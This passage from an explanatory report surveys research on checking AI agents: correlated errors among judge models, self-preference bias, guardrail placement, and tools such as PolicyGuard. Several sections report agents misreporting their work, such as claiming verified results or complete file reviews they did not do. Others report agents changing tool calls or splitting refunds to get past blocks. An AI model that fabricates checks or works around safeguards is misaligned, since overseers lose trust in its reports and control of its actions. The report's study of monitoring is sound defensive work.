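Most errors occurred early in the run. In the larger of the two collections, with 88 runs, the median error appeared 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. Of the errors, 42% were wrong decisions made despite adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as a check that no agent had carried out. In ten runs, a managing agent had given its team a garbled or different task, so the team answered the wrong question.

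In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those the agents saw it but did not act on it. One checking agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents usually retried or made a new plan that kept the false belief.

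The lack of successful repairs is less serious than it sounds, because the sample contains only failed runs. If an agent had repaired its error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The study shows how failures develop, but its sample can't be used to estimate how often agents correct themselves.

The annotating model also judged which controls could have caught each error. An independent reviewer that read the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the failures. A clear statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start, could have caught 67%, and checking the agent's beliefs against the actual files or databases could have caught 43%. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs, mostly because the fault lay in the plan or instructions and the agent would have repeated it.

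Wang and colleagues did not rerun the tasks with these controls, so the percentages are upper estimates of what the controls would prevent. They also did not have people check the annotations. Human labels from the original collection allow a partial comparison, in which the model's starting point was within one step of the decisive mistake they identified in 59% of cases.

A simple text search showed that a provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs of one system. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A customer-service workflow should pass such a case to a person instead of sending a default reply.

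### When no agent is responsible for the whole

Dividing work among agents can also make it less likely that any of them is responsible for dealing with errors. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams using the same Anthropic models. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

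Each team had a manager, which split the work into eight parts, and eight programmers, which could not message each other. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, programs built by teams caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than those built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other models. A model's results on one task are therefore weak evidence of how a team of its copies will do on another.

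Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent tested the complete program, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across all models, single agents had a 24-point advantage over teams. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the advantage to 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant. This is a statistical association, and it was weaker in the news task.

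The experiment also tested ways to improve the teams. The table gives the average change in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the original team.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | +12.5 points, not statistically significant |
| Safety document written by the manager before dividing the work | +15 points |
| One programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program | +26 points |
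| Safety document and responsible programmer together | +32 points |

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. The responsible programmer, or safety lead, could change any part of the program. The document did not lead to more testing, but it seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts. Combining the safety lead with the document was the most reliable remedy in both tasks, though one model's news teams still scored 8 points below a single agent. Similar measures also improved the ethical scores of teams writing consulting proposals with an older model, Opus 4.1.

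All the models came from one company, and none of the tasks involved customer service. The same gap could still appear in a refund workflow, where one agent may correctly approve a return and another correctly issue a payment, while neither checks whether the customer has already been refunded. Based on these experiments, a company that uses several agents should make one of them responsible for the whole case and let it correct the others' work.

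## How many errors a second-opinion model catches

An agent responsible for a whole case can correct the other agents' work only if it notices their mistakes, and so can a second-opinion model that reads a proposed refund before the shop pays it. The second model's objection can stop a wrong payment, but if it agrees, both models may be right or both may have made the same mistake. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the refund is correct when the two models share more mistakes.

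### The formula for false agreement

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the term "false agreement" for two models accepting the same false statement. For example, both might accept that a customer is entitled to a refund when she is not.

Suppose the first model accepts a share p1 of false statements and the second accepts a share p2. If their errors are independent, both accept a share p1·p2 of them. To allow for shared mistakes, let E1 be 1 when the first model accepts a false statement and 0 when it rejects it, and define E2 likewise for the second. The average of E1 is p1, and its standard deviation is √(p1(1−p1)). The product E1·E2 is 1 only when both models accept the false statement, so its average is the rate of false agreement, FA.

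The covariance of E1 and E2 is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or FA − p1·p2. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation of the errors, ρ. Solving for FA gives

**FA = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))**

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the extra overlap from statements that both models tend to get wrong. FA cannot exceed the smaller of the two error rates, because both models cannot be wrong together more often than the better one is wrong.

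If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of statements. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors adds about 2 percentage points (0.3 × √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.95)), which raises false agreement to about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, reached when the weaker model also gets wrong every statement that the better model gets wrong.

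| Correlation of errors | False statements both accept | Better model's errors that the other exposes | Worse model's errors that the better one exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% | 75% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5% | 0% | 50% |

Out of 1,000 claims that break the refund policy, these two models would both accept 5 if their errors were independent, and about 25 if their errors had a correlation of 0.3. In the second case, a company that estimated the number of wrong payments by multiplying the two error rates would get a figure about five times too low.

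If both models have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of one model's errors that the other exposes is (1−p)(1−ρ). When ρ is 0.3, that share stays below 70% however accurate the models are, although more accurate models make fewer errors in total.

### Evidence that models share mistakes

Two papers from 2025 found that different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

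Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, because two accurate models that both gave the right answer would be counted as making the same error.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure of similarity that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But the small Qwen model scored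 lower than the Llama model on the multiple-choice version of the test, which had an answer key (41% compared with 51%).

Goel and colleagues point out that these correlations do not prove that similarity causes the higher scores. Similarity could plausibly raise scores because a judge that would itself give a wrong answer will also mark that answer correct when another model gives it.

### What pairing model families gains

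If models from the same company share more mistakes, checking with another company's model should help. To measure how much, Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models from five families judge claims from five datasets. The models ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The claims included simple facts, popular misconceptions and statements about short texts.

Each claim received two verdicts, the model's own yes-or-no answer and that of a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The models said yes more readily than the probes, so the answers were adjusted until both methods accepted the same number of claims. After this adjustment, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims, while both probes in a pair accepted 9.1%. The probes did better because they were more accurate, although their errors were at least as correlated as the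 models'.

With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family. On average, the less accurate probe in a pair exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

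Lower correlation helped so little partly because about half of the false agreement was overlap expected by chance. That proportion depends on the error rates. If two models both accept 30% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, chance accounts for 9 percentage points of false agreement and correlation for about 6. If both accept only 5%, chance accounts for 0.25 points and correlation for 1.4. A company with accurate models therefore has relatively more to gain from reducing the correlation, but it can't assume that choosing a second model from a different brand will do so.

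The models in this experiment judged fixed claims, not each other's work. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model checks text that another has written, because a wrong answer may come with a persuasive explanation. The models also answered without reasoning first, whereas a company would normally let a checking model reason before it answers.

### A consistency check without an answer key

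A company can calculate false agreement only if it knows which statements are false, and for live cases it usually doesn't. Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", and ask each model about each claim separately. Exactly one of the claims is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about the other. If two models both accept both claims, they have made the same error.

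Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both models also accept the true claim. The check then proves that false agreement is at least 6%, without anyone having to do the arithmetic. It misses the other 4 pairs, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones.

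A shop could ask two models whether a return arrived within the 30-day limit and, separately, whether it arrived after the limit. If both models read 03/04 as 3 April when the warehouse meant 4 March, their answers will be consistent but wrong, and the check will miss the error.

After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the check detected 30% to 78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but the check could prove only 2% to 11% of the accepted claims false. Because the check misses many shared errors, a low result is no reason to trust a pair of models, though a high result is still a good reason to reject the pair.

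The probes' uncertainty helped somewhat to find the remaining errors. Among the 10% of jointly accepted claims that the less certain probe came closest to rejecting, 23% were false, compared with 10% in a random sample. A company can use this uncertainty to decide which cases a person should read when the probes agree, but only if it has access to the model's internal activity, which providers of commercial models generally don't offer.

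### Why nine judges may be worth two

Adding models to catch what one checker misses can provide much less extra information than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimates that nine models carry only about two votes' worth of information. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and counted as correct the answer that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

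The calculation uses a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 for survey samples. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

**effective votes = k / (1 + (k−1)·ρ)**

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes.

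On the main set of 1,000 questions, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two other sets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Choosing the best model requires questions with known answers, but weighting the votes by each model's known accuracy also barely helped. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families, and the most correlated pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

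The questions were often ambiguous, so some of the "errors" were reasonable minority readings, but this doesn't explain the whole result. On questions where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes, and on a separate test of choosing the better of two answers they were worth 2.0.

Instead of taking a majority vote, a company could accept a verdict only when all nine models agree and send everything else to a person. In Kohli's main test, the models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 questions and wrong on 29 of those. The best single model made 282 errors, so this rule would have let through about a tenth as many. But people would have had to decide the other 681 questions, which would remove most of the saving the agent was meant to produce.

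### Models' preference for their own output

Using the same model to do the work and check it is also a problem because models tend to overrate their own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a similar bias in customer service in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, where four models scored how well agents handled simulated complaints. Each judge favoured agents from its own model family, by between 0.09 standard deviations (GPT-5) and 0.27 (Llama 3.3). The agents' ranking was broadly the same whichever model judged them, so the bias matters mainly when a company is choosing between agents of similar quality.

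Some apparent self-preference is justified. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better, and that early studies did not separate this from bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having models make selections instead of writing text. The self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made a selection. Judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, even if the label was false.

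Leaving the author's identity out of the checking model's prompt is easy, but it may not be enough to stop the model from favouring its own work in longer texts. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference persisted when judges scored answers against a list of specific criteria, and that it was stronger when a judge recognised its own output.

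When a model's check can stop a payment, whether it accepts its own errors matters more than whether it likes its own writing. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage* with six models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had given them. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each error was, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own.

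### An experiment with planted errors

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured how many errors two reviews find together. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 30 test pieces in Korean, a mix of program code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. The experiment compared ten ways of reviewing the pieces over 900 sessions, using Claude and three models from OpenAI and Google.

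Two reviews by Claude, each in a new session without the original conversation, together found 42.7% of the planted errors. One such review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. Mixed pairs also found more errors in other combinations of the repeated runs, with 45% to 57% compared with 30% to 43% for pairs of Claude reviews. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total by only 1.3 percentage points.

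It is less clear that the gain came from using two different models, because GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% of the errors, and the mixed pair's 4-point lead over them was not statistically significant. Using a different model did not help when that model was weak. A review by the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash found 20% to 24% of the errors on average, compared with 27% for a new session of Claude.

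The scoring may also be unreliable, because a program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors by location and keywords, and Song did not check its decisions by hand. The keywords were mostly Korean, but in the main comparison 20 of the 30 reviews in the first Claude set were in English, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. The Claude reviews came from an earlier experiment whose original outputs no longer exist. Song also repeated the comparison on public data from another test and found no detectable advantage for mixed pairs.

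Even the best pair missed 65 of the 150 errors. The reviewers also raised many false alarms. Depending on the type of review, only 21% to 35% of their findings matched a planted error. Some of the rest may have been real defects Claude introduced by accident, but a company would have to pay someone to check them.

False alarms are a bigger problem when errors are rare. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 refunds and 500 of them are wrong. A checking model that flags half of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones will stop 250 wrong refunds and 475 correct ones. About two in three flags would be mistaken, and staff might start to dismiss them all.

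### Choosing a checking model and its evidence

The evidence for using a different model is stronger when the models check actual work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (*When Does Verification Pay Off?*, 2025) had 37 models judge their own and each other's solutions to nine sets of problems. The researchers measured how much more accurate the accepted solutions were than the solver's answers overall. The gain was largest when the checker came from a different model family than the solver and smallest when a model checked itself. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong solutions it accepted.

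Gorbett and colleagues found only a tiny benefit, perhaps because their models judged fixed claims and were not shown another model's reasoning. A model that checks a solution is shown that reasoning, and may accept it too readily if it resembles its own. A second opinion on a refund is closer to checking a solution, so a model from another family is a sensible first choice. Lu and colleagues also found larger gains on logic and mathematics than on factual questions. A checking model is therefore more likely to notice faulty reasoning than an invented guarantee term, unless it can read the guarantee.

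Making the checker more accurate can help as much as making its errors less correlated with the agent's. In the earlier example, the agent accepts 10% of false claims, the checker accepts 5%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, so the checker catches 75% of the agent's errors. Halving the checker's error rate would raise this to 83%, and lowering the correlation to 0.2 would raise it to 82%. It may be hard to do both, because more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes.

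Using a weak checker to save money is risky because it can miss errors and reject correct work. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test with difficult mathematics, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify errors in stronger models' answers, while its own errors were easier for all three tested models to catch. Kim and colleagues found that judge models underestimated models more accurate than themselves, since a judge that gets a question wrong will reject the right answer to it.

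Starting the check in a fresh context, without the conversation that produced the answer, is easy but helps little by itself. In Song's experiment, it raised a combined score for errors found and false alarms from 27.1% to 28.6%, not a significant difference. Asking the model to look again in the same conversation lowered the score to 21.7%. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, which always used a fresh context, models still accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. When the models solved the problem again without seeing the first answer, they repeated the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. These were small models working on hard images, and false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images, so the rates would probably be lower for a refund decision. The repeated errors still show that a fresh context isn't enough, because the model has the same weaknesses when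 it looks at the same material again.

Checking an answer against new evidence can catch errors that switching models cannot. If a search returns the guarantee for the wrong kettle, a second model given the same guarantee will probably approve the answer, however capable it is. A checker that looks up the order and fetches the guarantee itself might notice the mismatch. Wrong values that look plausible have to be compared with another source. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with faulty tools in which agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

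Jin and colleagues got better results by checking for one observation that could prove the answer wrong. Their method finds a visible detail on which the proposed answer and an alternative differ, then asks the model about that detail without showing it either answer. In a first test, this caught 24% of the wrong answers that the ordinary check had accepted, while overturning 12% of the correct ones. For a refund request, the checker might receive only the photograph and the question "Which part is cracked?" Code could then compare its reply with the complaint.

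Records of what the agent did are even better evidence. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that read the state of the software agreed with human graders on 113 of 120 computer tasks, while a model that judged from screenshots and the agent's own log agreed on 95. The test system in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) uses the shop's records to establish what the agent looked up and changed. It uses a judging model only for questions that the records can't be used to answer, such as whether a reply was clear. Checks written in code are better suited to establishing what the agent did, which leaves the second-opinion model with questions of judgement.

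A model with access to the evidence may not read it. Wang and colleagues also cite a test in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The workflow should therefore record which documents the checker opened and disregard its approval if it skipped any it was supposed to review.

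A company can measure how well a checker works by collecting errors its agent has made, mixing them with correct proposals and counting how many of each the checker rejects. Errors invented for the test are a poor substitute because they may be easier to spot than the errors that the agent makes and the checker also misses. If the checker rejects 60 out of 100 real errors, its true catch rate is probably between 50% and 69%. That range is narrow enough to rule out the 90% expected if the two models' errors were independent, but too wide to choose between two checkers that differ by a few percentage points.

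## Where to place checks and when they should block

A blocking check can stop a reply or action before it takes effect, while an observing check only records a problem. For example, a checker that rejects 60 out of 100 wrong refunds saves money only if it runs before the shop pays. If it runs afterwards, it only lists the 60 mistakes.

### Four places for a check

| Place | What the check can read | Delay | Cost of a wrong block |
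|---|---|---|---|
| On the incoming message | The conversation so far, but not what the agent will do | Before every answer, unless the agent starts work at the same time | An honest customer gets no help |
| Before a tool call that changes something | The exact action, the conversation and the records | Only when the agent proposes such a call | The agent has to try again, or a valid refund goes unpaid |
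| Before the reply goes out | The whole reply, but any actions have already taken effect | Before every reply | A vague answer or an unnecessary transfer to staff |
| After the conversation | Everything, including the customer's reaction | None | No block, but a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time |

A check on the incoming message is useful for requests the agent should never handle, such as a request for legal advice. It is poorly suited to enforcing a refund policy, because the system has not yet looked up the order. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents starts this check at the same time as the agent by default. This saves time, but the agent may already have used a tool by the time the check flags the message. If the agent can make payments, the check should finish before the agent starts.

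OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends placing a check next to any tool that changes something. In OpenAI's toolkit, a check on incoming messages runs only for the first agent in a chain, and a check on replies runs only for the agent that writes the final answer. If one agent receives the request, another pays the refund and a third writes to the customer, neither check covers the payment. A check attached to the payment tool runs no matter which agent calls the tool.

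A check on the reply is still necessary because an agent can promise a refund without calling any tool. This check adds the most noticeable delay, since the customer can't start reading until it is finished. The alternative is to show the reply as the model writes it and check it at the same time, which OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes as faster but less safe. A shop could show parcel updates immediately and hold back any reply about refunds or guarantees until it has been checked.

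A review after the conversation comes too late to block anything, but it may still find a mistake while the company can reverse it.

Designers also have to decide what happens when a check fails to run. OpenAI's library of ready-made checks lets the message through by default. That is reasonable for a check on tone but dangerous for a check on payments. If a payment check doesn't return an answer in time, the code should hold the payment and pass the case to a person.

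### Observing and blocking at Sierra

Sierra uses both kinds of check, according to its *Confidence in every conversation*. Supervisors are models that review each reply as the agent generates it, and they can correct the reply or pass the customer to a person. Monitors read every conversation and flag those that need attention.

According to Sierra's *From LLMs to enterprise-grade agents*, one supervisor screens incoming messages for attempts to manipulate the agent, and others check its actions and replies. On high-risk topics, supervisors can switch from observing to intercepting. If correcting a reply would change its meaning or take too long, the supervisor can escalate the conversation or end it.

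Sierra checks some types of instruction more strictly than others. It accepts a robotic reply when the alternative is to risk fraud. But if a customer mentions a competitor's product, a supervisor can steer the agent away from the subject without ending the conversation. Sierra gives agents more freedom in following ordinary procedures, because repeatedly demanding an order number may only annoy a frustrated customer, and it gives them the most freedom in tone.

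Sierra does not report how many errors its supervisors catch or how many good replies they block. A company can measure both for its own checks by first running each new check in observing mode and having staff judge the cases it would have blocked.

Suppose a check would have stopped 250 wrong refunds and 475 correct ones, as in the earlier example of 10,000 proposals. If each wrong refund costs $40, blocking prevents a loss of $10,000, so it is worthwhile only if each wrong block costs less than about $21 in staff time and lost business. If the check stopped the same numbers of wrong and correct changes to login details, where a mistake costs $2,000, blocking would be worthwhile even if each wrong block cost $1,000. This calculation requires staff to review only the flagged cases, but it assumes that a justified block prevents the error.

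### Which rules belong in code

Suppose the shop's policy allows the agent to refund up to £100 if the customer asks within 30 days of delivery, or later with a reasonable excuse. Code can compare the amount with the limit and count the days since the delivery date in the carrier's records. It gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to run, though someone must first decide whether the day of delivery counts. A model or a person has to judge whether three weeks in hospital or a busy month at work is a reasonable excuse, because no fixed procedure can settle that.

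Code should therefore check the amount first and pass anything above £100 to an employee. It then checks the date, and if the request is in time, the customer's explanation doesn't matter. Only late requests go to a model, which reads the explanation and any evidence. The shop can limit the model's discretion with another rule in code, for example that only a person may approve a refund after 90 days.

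Designers can put a condition on the wrong side of this boundary in two ways. If they leave the excuse to code, the program may check only whether the customer has filled in a box marked "reason", so any explanation will pass. If they leave the date to a model, they pay for a model call to subtract one date from another, and the model may get it wrong.

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether models can themselves tell which conditions a fixed procedure can check and which require judgment. Four models classified 832 conditions from sources such as the EU's AI Act, guidance from the US broker regulator FINRA, and the rules of a credit agent already in use.

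The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but made opposite mistakes on the regulatory texts. GPT-4o labelled 74% of the checkable conditions as requiring judgment and only 1% of the judgment conditions as checkable, while Llama 3.1 labelled 37% of the judgment conditions as checkable. On the credit agent's own rules, all four models labelled too many conditions as checkable. GPT-4o, the most cautious model on the regulatory texts, was the least cautious here, labelling 71% of the judgment conditions as checkable.

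For every check in code, designers should ask who writes the data it reads. For example, one of the credit agent's rules forbids it to mark a customer's consent as logged unless the customer has explicitly consented. Code can easily read the consent field, but the agent fills it in, so the check would only confirm what the agent recorded, not whether the customer consented.

Asking several models helps only when they make different mistakes. When all four called a condition checkable, they were right 97% of the time on the regulatory texts but only 83% of the time on the credit agent's rules. The figures for the agent's rules are rough because only 24 of its conditions required judgment. The reference labels for the regulatory texts came from a language model. The four models are old, but a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added did even worse on the agent's rules, wrongly calling 92% of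 the judgment conditions checkable.

A shop with a few dozen refund rules can avoid the problem by having staff sort the rules once. This is harder for a bank, which may have to follow thousands of rules that regulators wrote.

### Checking an action or guiding the whole procedure

Many rules concern what an agent must do before it acts, such as getting the customer's clear agreement before it cancels a flight. The system in Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, enforces such rules with a model's check before every tool call that changes something:

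1. Before the agent goes into service, a language model turns the company's policy into a checklist for each tool that can change something.
2. When the agent proposes to use one of these tools, code holds the call back. Calls that only read data go ahead unchecked.
3. A verifier, which is a separate model call, receives the proposed call, the policy, the checklist and the conversation, including the results of earlier tool calls. It marks each requirement as met or not met.
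4. If the verifier approves, code carries out the call. If not, the agent receives a short message that names the missing step, such as offering travel insurance, and can try again.

Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuard on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks with simulated customers. They later tested a second system, PolicyGuide, on the same tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that an agent running on GPT 5.4 completed correctly in all four attempts.

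| | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114 tasks) | Telecoms (114 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added check | 46% | 60% | 19% |
| Agent reviews its own call | 50% | not tested | not tested |
| ToolGuard (code that checks the call's details) | 52% | not tested | not tested |
| PolicyGuard | 58% | 61% | 20% |
| PolicyGuide | 62% | 61% | 61% |

On the airline tasks, PolicyGuard added 12 points and the agent's review of its own calls added 4, although both used the same model, policy and checklist. This is evidence for a separate verifier, but the 8-point difference is only four tasks. PolicyGuard also added 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

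ToolGuard, an earlier system, checks the details of a call with code that doesn't read the conversation. It lowered success by 14 points for Sonnet and 4 for Gemini because it blocked too many legitimate changes. It stopped 71% to 79% of proposed calls, compared with 37% to 58% for PolicyGuard, but it let more calls through on tasks where the agent should have refused.

Better programming can't fully solve this problem unless the guard has access to the conversation. For example, a request to book a flight is right only if the customer has confirmed it. A guard that reads only the request must treat confirmed and unconfirmed bookings alike, so it gets one of them wrong. Kang and colleagues found that 29 of the airline's 43 requirements depended on the conversation or on earlier lookups.

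PolicyGuard mainly stopped wrong actions. With each of the three models, the agent succeeded on all 24 airline tasks in which it had to refuse a request. Of the 26 tasks that required a change, it completed at most two more than without PolicyGuard. PolicyGuard also made little difference in telecoms, where repairing a phone connection takes a long series of diagnostic steps. An agent can make mistakes in many of these steps without proposing a call that the verifier would check.

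*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) therefore intervenes earlier. A language model first turns the policy into a flowchart, which the researchers compared with the original policy. Before the agent answers each customer message, a verifier works out how far each open request has progressed and finds its first incomplete step. It then adds an instruction for that step to the agent's input. Code stores the position in the flowchart so the verifier can continue from there after the next message. If the agent issues a call to make a change too early, code removes the call and the verifier issues a new instruction.

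The large gain in telecoms required both the flowchart and the separate verifier. On a subset of 40 telecoms tasks, the agent succeeded on 25% without help and on 32.5% with the flowchart in its own prompt. A verifier that used the policy text raised success to 35%, and one that used the flowchart raised it to 67.5%. This result is compatible with the earlier finding that an agent does better with the whole procedure in its prompt, because the agent here kept the full policy and also received the instructions.

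PolicyGuide costs about $0.40 per conversation, or 8% of the saving if the agent saves $5. But its block is weak because, after removing one call, it doesn't stop another until the customer writes again, so an agent that ignores the instruction and repeats the call will succeed. It also lets calls through if the verifier fails. On the 24 airline tasks that required a refusal, the GPT 5.4 agent succeeded on 22 with PolicyGuide and all 24 with PolicyGuard. A company could use PolicyGuide's instructions for long procedures and put a strict check in front of the payment tool.

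### What a check adds and which steps need one

A check can easily get credit for gains that come from the rest of the system. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026), a study by the company that makes the business-analysis agent Leni, measured the check's contribution separately. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the underlying model scored 80.25% alone and the full system scored 91.25%. Better prompts and the surrounding program accounted for 9.5 points of the gain, and the check for 1.5.

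After the agent edits a spreadsheet, separate software recalculates the formulas and a small, specially trained model compares the results with the task. The agent had made errors in 40 of the 397 spreadsheets checked. The check caught 8 of them and raised no false alarms, and the agent repaired 6 of the 8. When the model that had edited the spreadsheets also did the comparison, the agent repaired 2. That result comes from a single run and does not show whether the small model did better because of its training or because it was checking another model's work.

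Dastidar also gives a condition for when a check improves accuracy. Let p be the share of steps that are correct before the check, c the share of errors it catches and r the share of caught errors that the agent repairs. Let f be the share of correct steps that the check wrongly flags, and b the share of those that the agent then spoils. The check helps if

**(1 − p)·c·r > p·f·b**

The left side is the share of steps that the agent repairs, and the right side is the share that it spoils. In the refund example, 95% of proposals are correct. The check catches half of the errors and flags 5% of the correct proposals. If the agent repairs three quarters of the errors caught, the check improves accuracy only when the agent spoils fewer than about 39% of the correct proposals it has to revise.

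Checking every step can also be slow and expensive. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *Sherlock* that a single check can make a step take up to 28.9 times as long and cost up to 53.2 times as much, depending on the method and the task. To find which steps most need a check, they introduced faults into each step of more than 100 workflows and measured the effect on the final result. Some faults changed the step's instructions, while others removed part of its input or replaced its output.

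In the Sherlock experiments, faults in the last step did the most damage, because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step came next, followed by those in steps that combine several inputs. Sherlock adds checks in this order until it reaches the budget. For a refund, this would mean checking the payment and the reply first, then the router's label. The experiments used small models on reasoning, mathematics and programming tasks, so a company should test this order on its own cases.

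Sherlock also starts later steps while a check runs and discards their work if the check fails. This shortened the time to a checked result by up to 48.7%. A shop could look up an order while a check runs, but a payment has to wait until the check passes because the shop can't discard it.

### What happens after a block

A block stops only one version of an action. The agent may then correct its mistake, or the workflow may escalate the case to a person. But the agent may also make a cosmetic change that gets the same mistake past the check. If code rejects a £240 refund because the limit is £100, the agent could issue three £80 refunds instead. To prevent this, the limit must apply to the total for the order.

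An agent is more likely to correct a mistake if the refusal explains what is missing. In the airline experiment, ToolGuard returned a fixed error message, while PolicyGuard named the missing step. On tasks that required a change, ToolGuard lengthened conversations by 3.9 to 5.8 turns on average, and PolicyGuard by 1.7 to 3.8. Without a guard, Sonnet 4.6 skipped a required lookup before 14.7% of the changes it made. That share rose to 35.5% with ToolGuard and fell to 4.2% with PolicyGuard. One likely explanation for the rise is that the agent altered the details of its calls until ToolGuard accepted them.

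*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) shows how often serious errors remain after a justified block. In the study, six agents wrote summaries and status updates for simulated patients. In almost half of the 1,638 runs, one document contained a misleading statement, such as the wrong side for a collapsed lung.

Agents made at least one serious error in 19.4% of runs when only access permissions restricted them. The rate was 16.7% when code also enforced 11 rules, but this reduction could be due to chance. When a model reviewed each entry as well, the rate was 13.2%. Of the 170 runs with at least one justified block, 41 still ended with a serious error. Sometimes the agent deleted the claim that the check had rejected and resubmitted the rest, including the misleading content.

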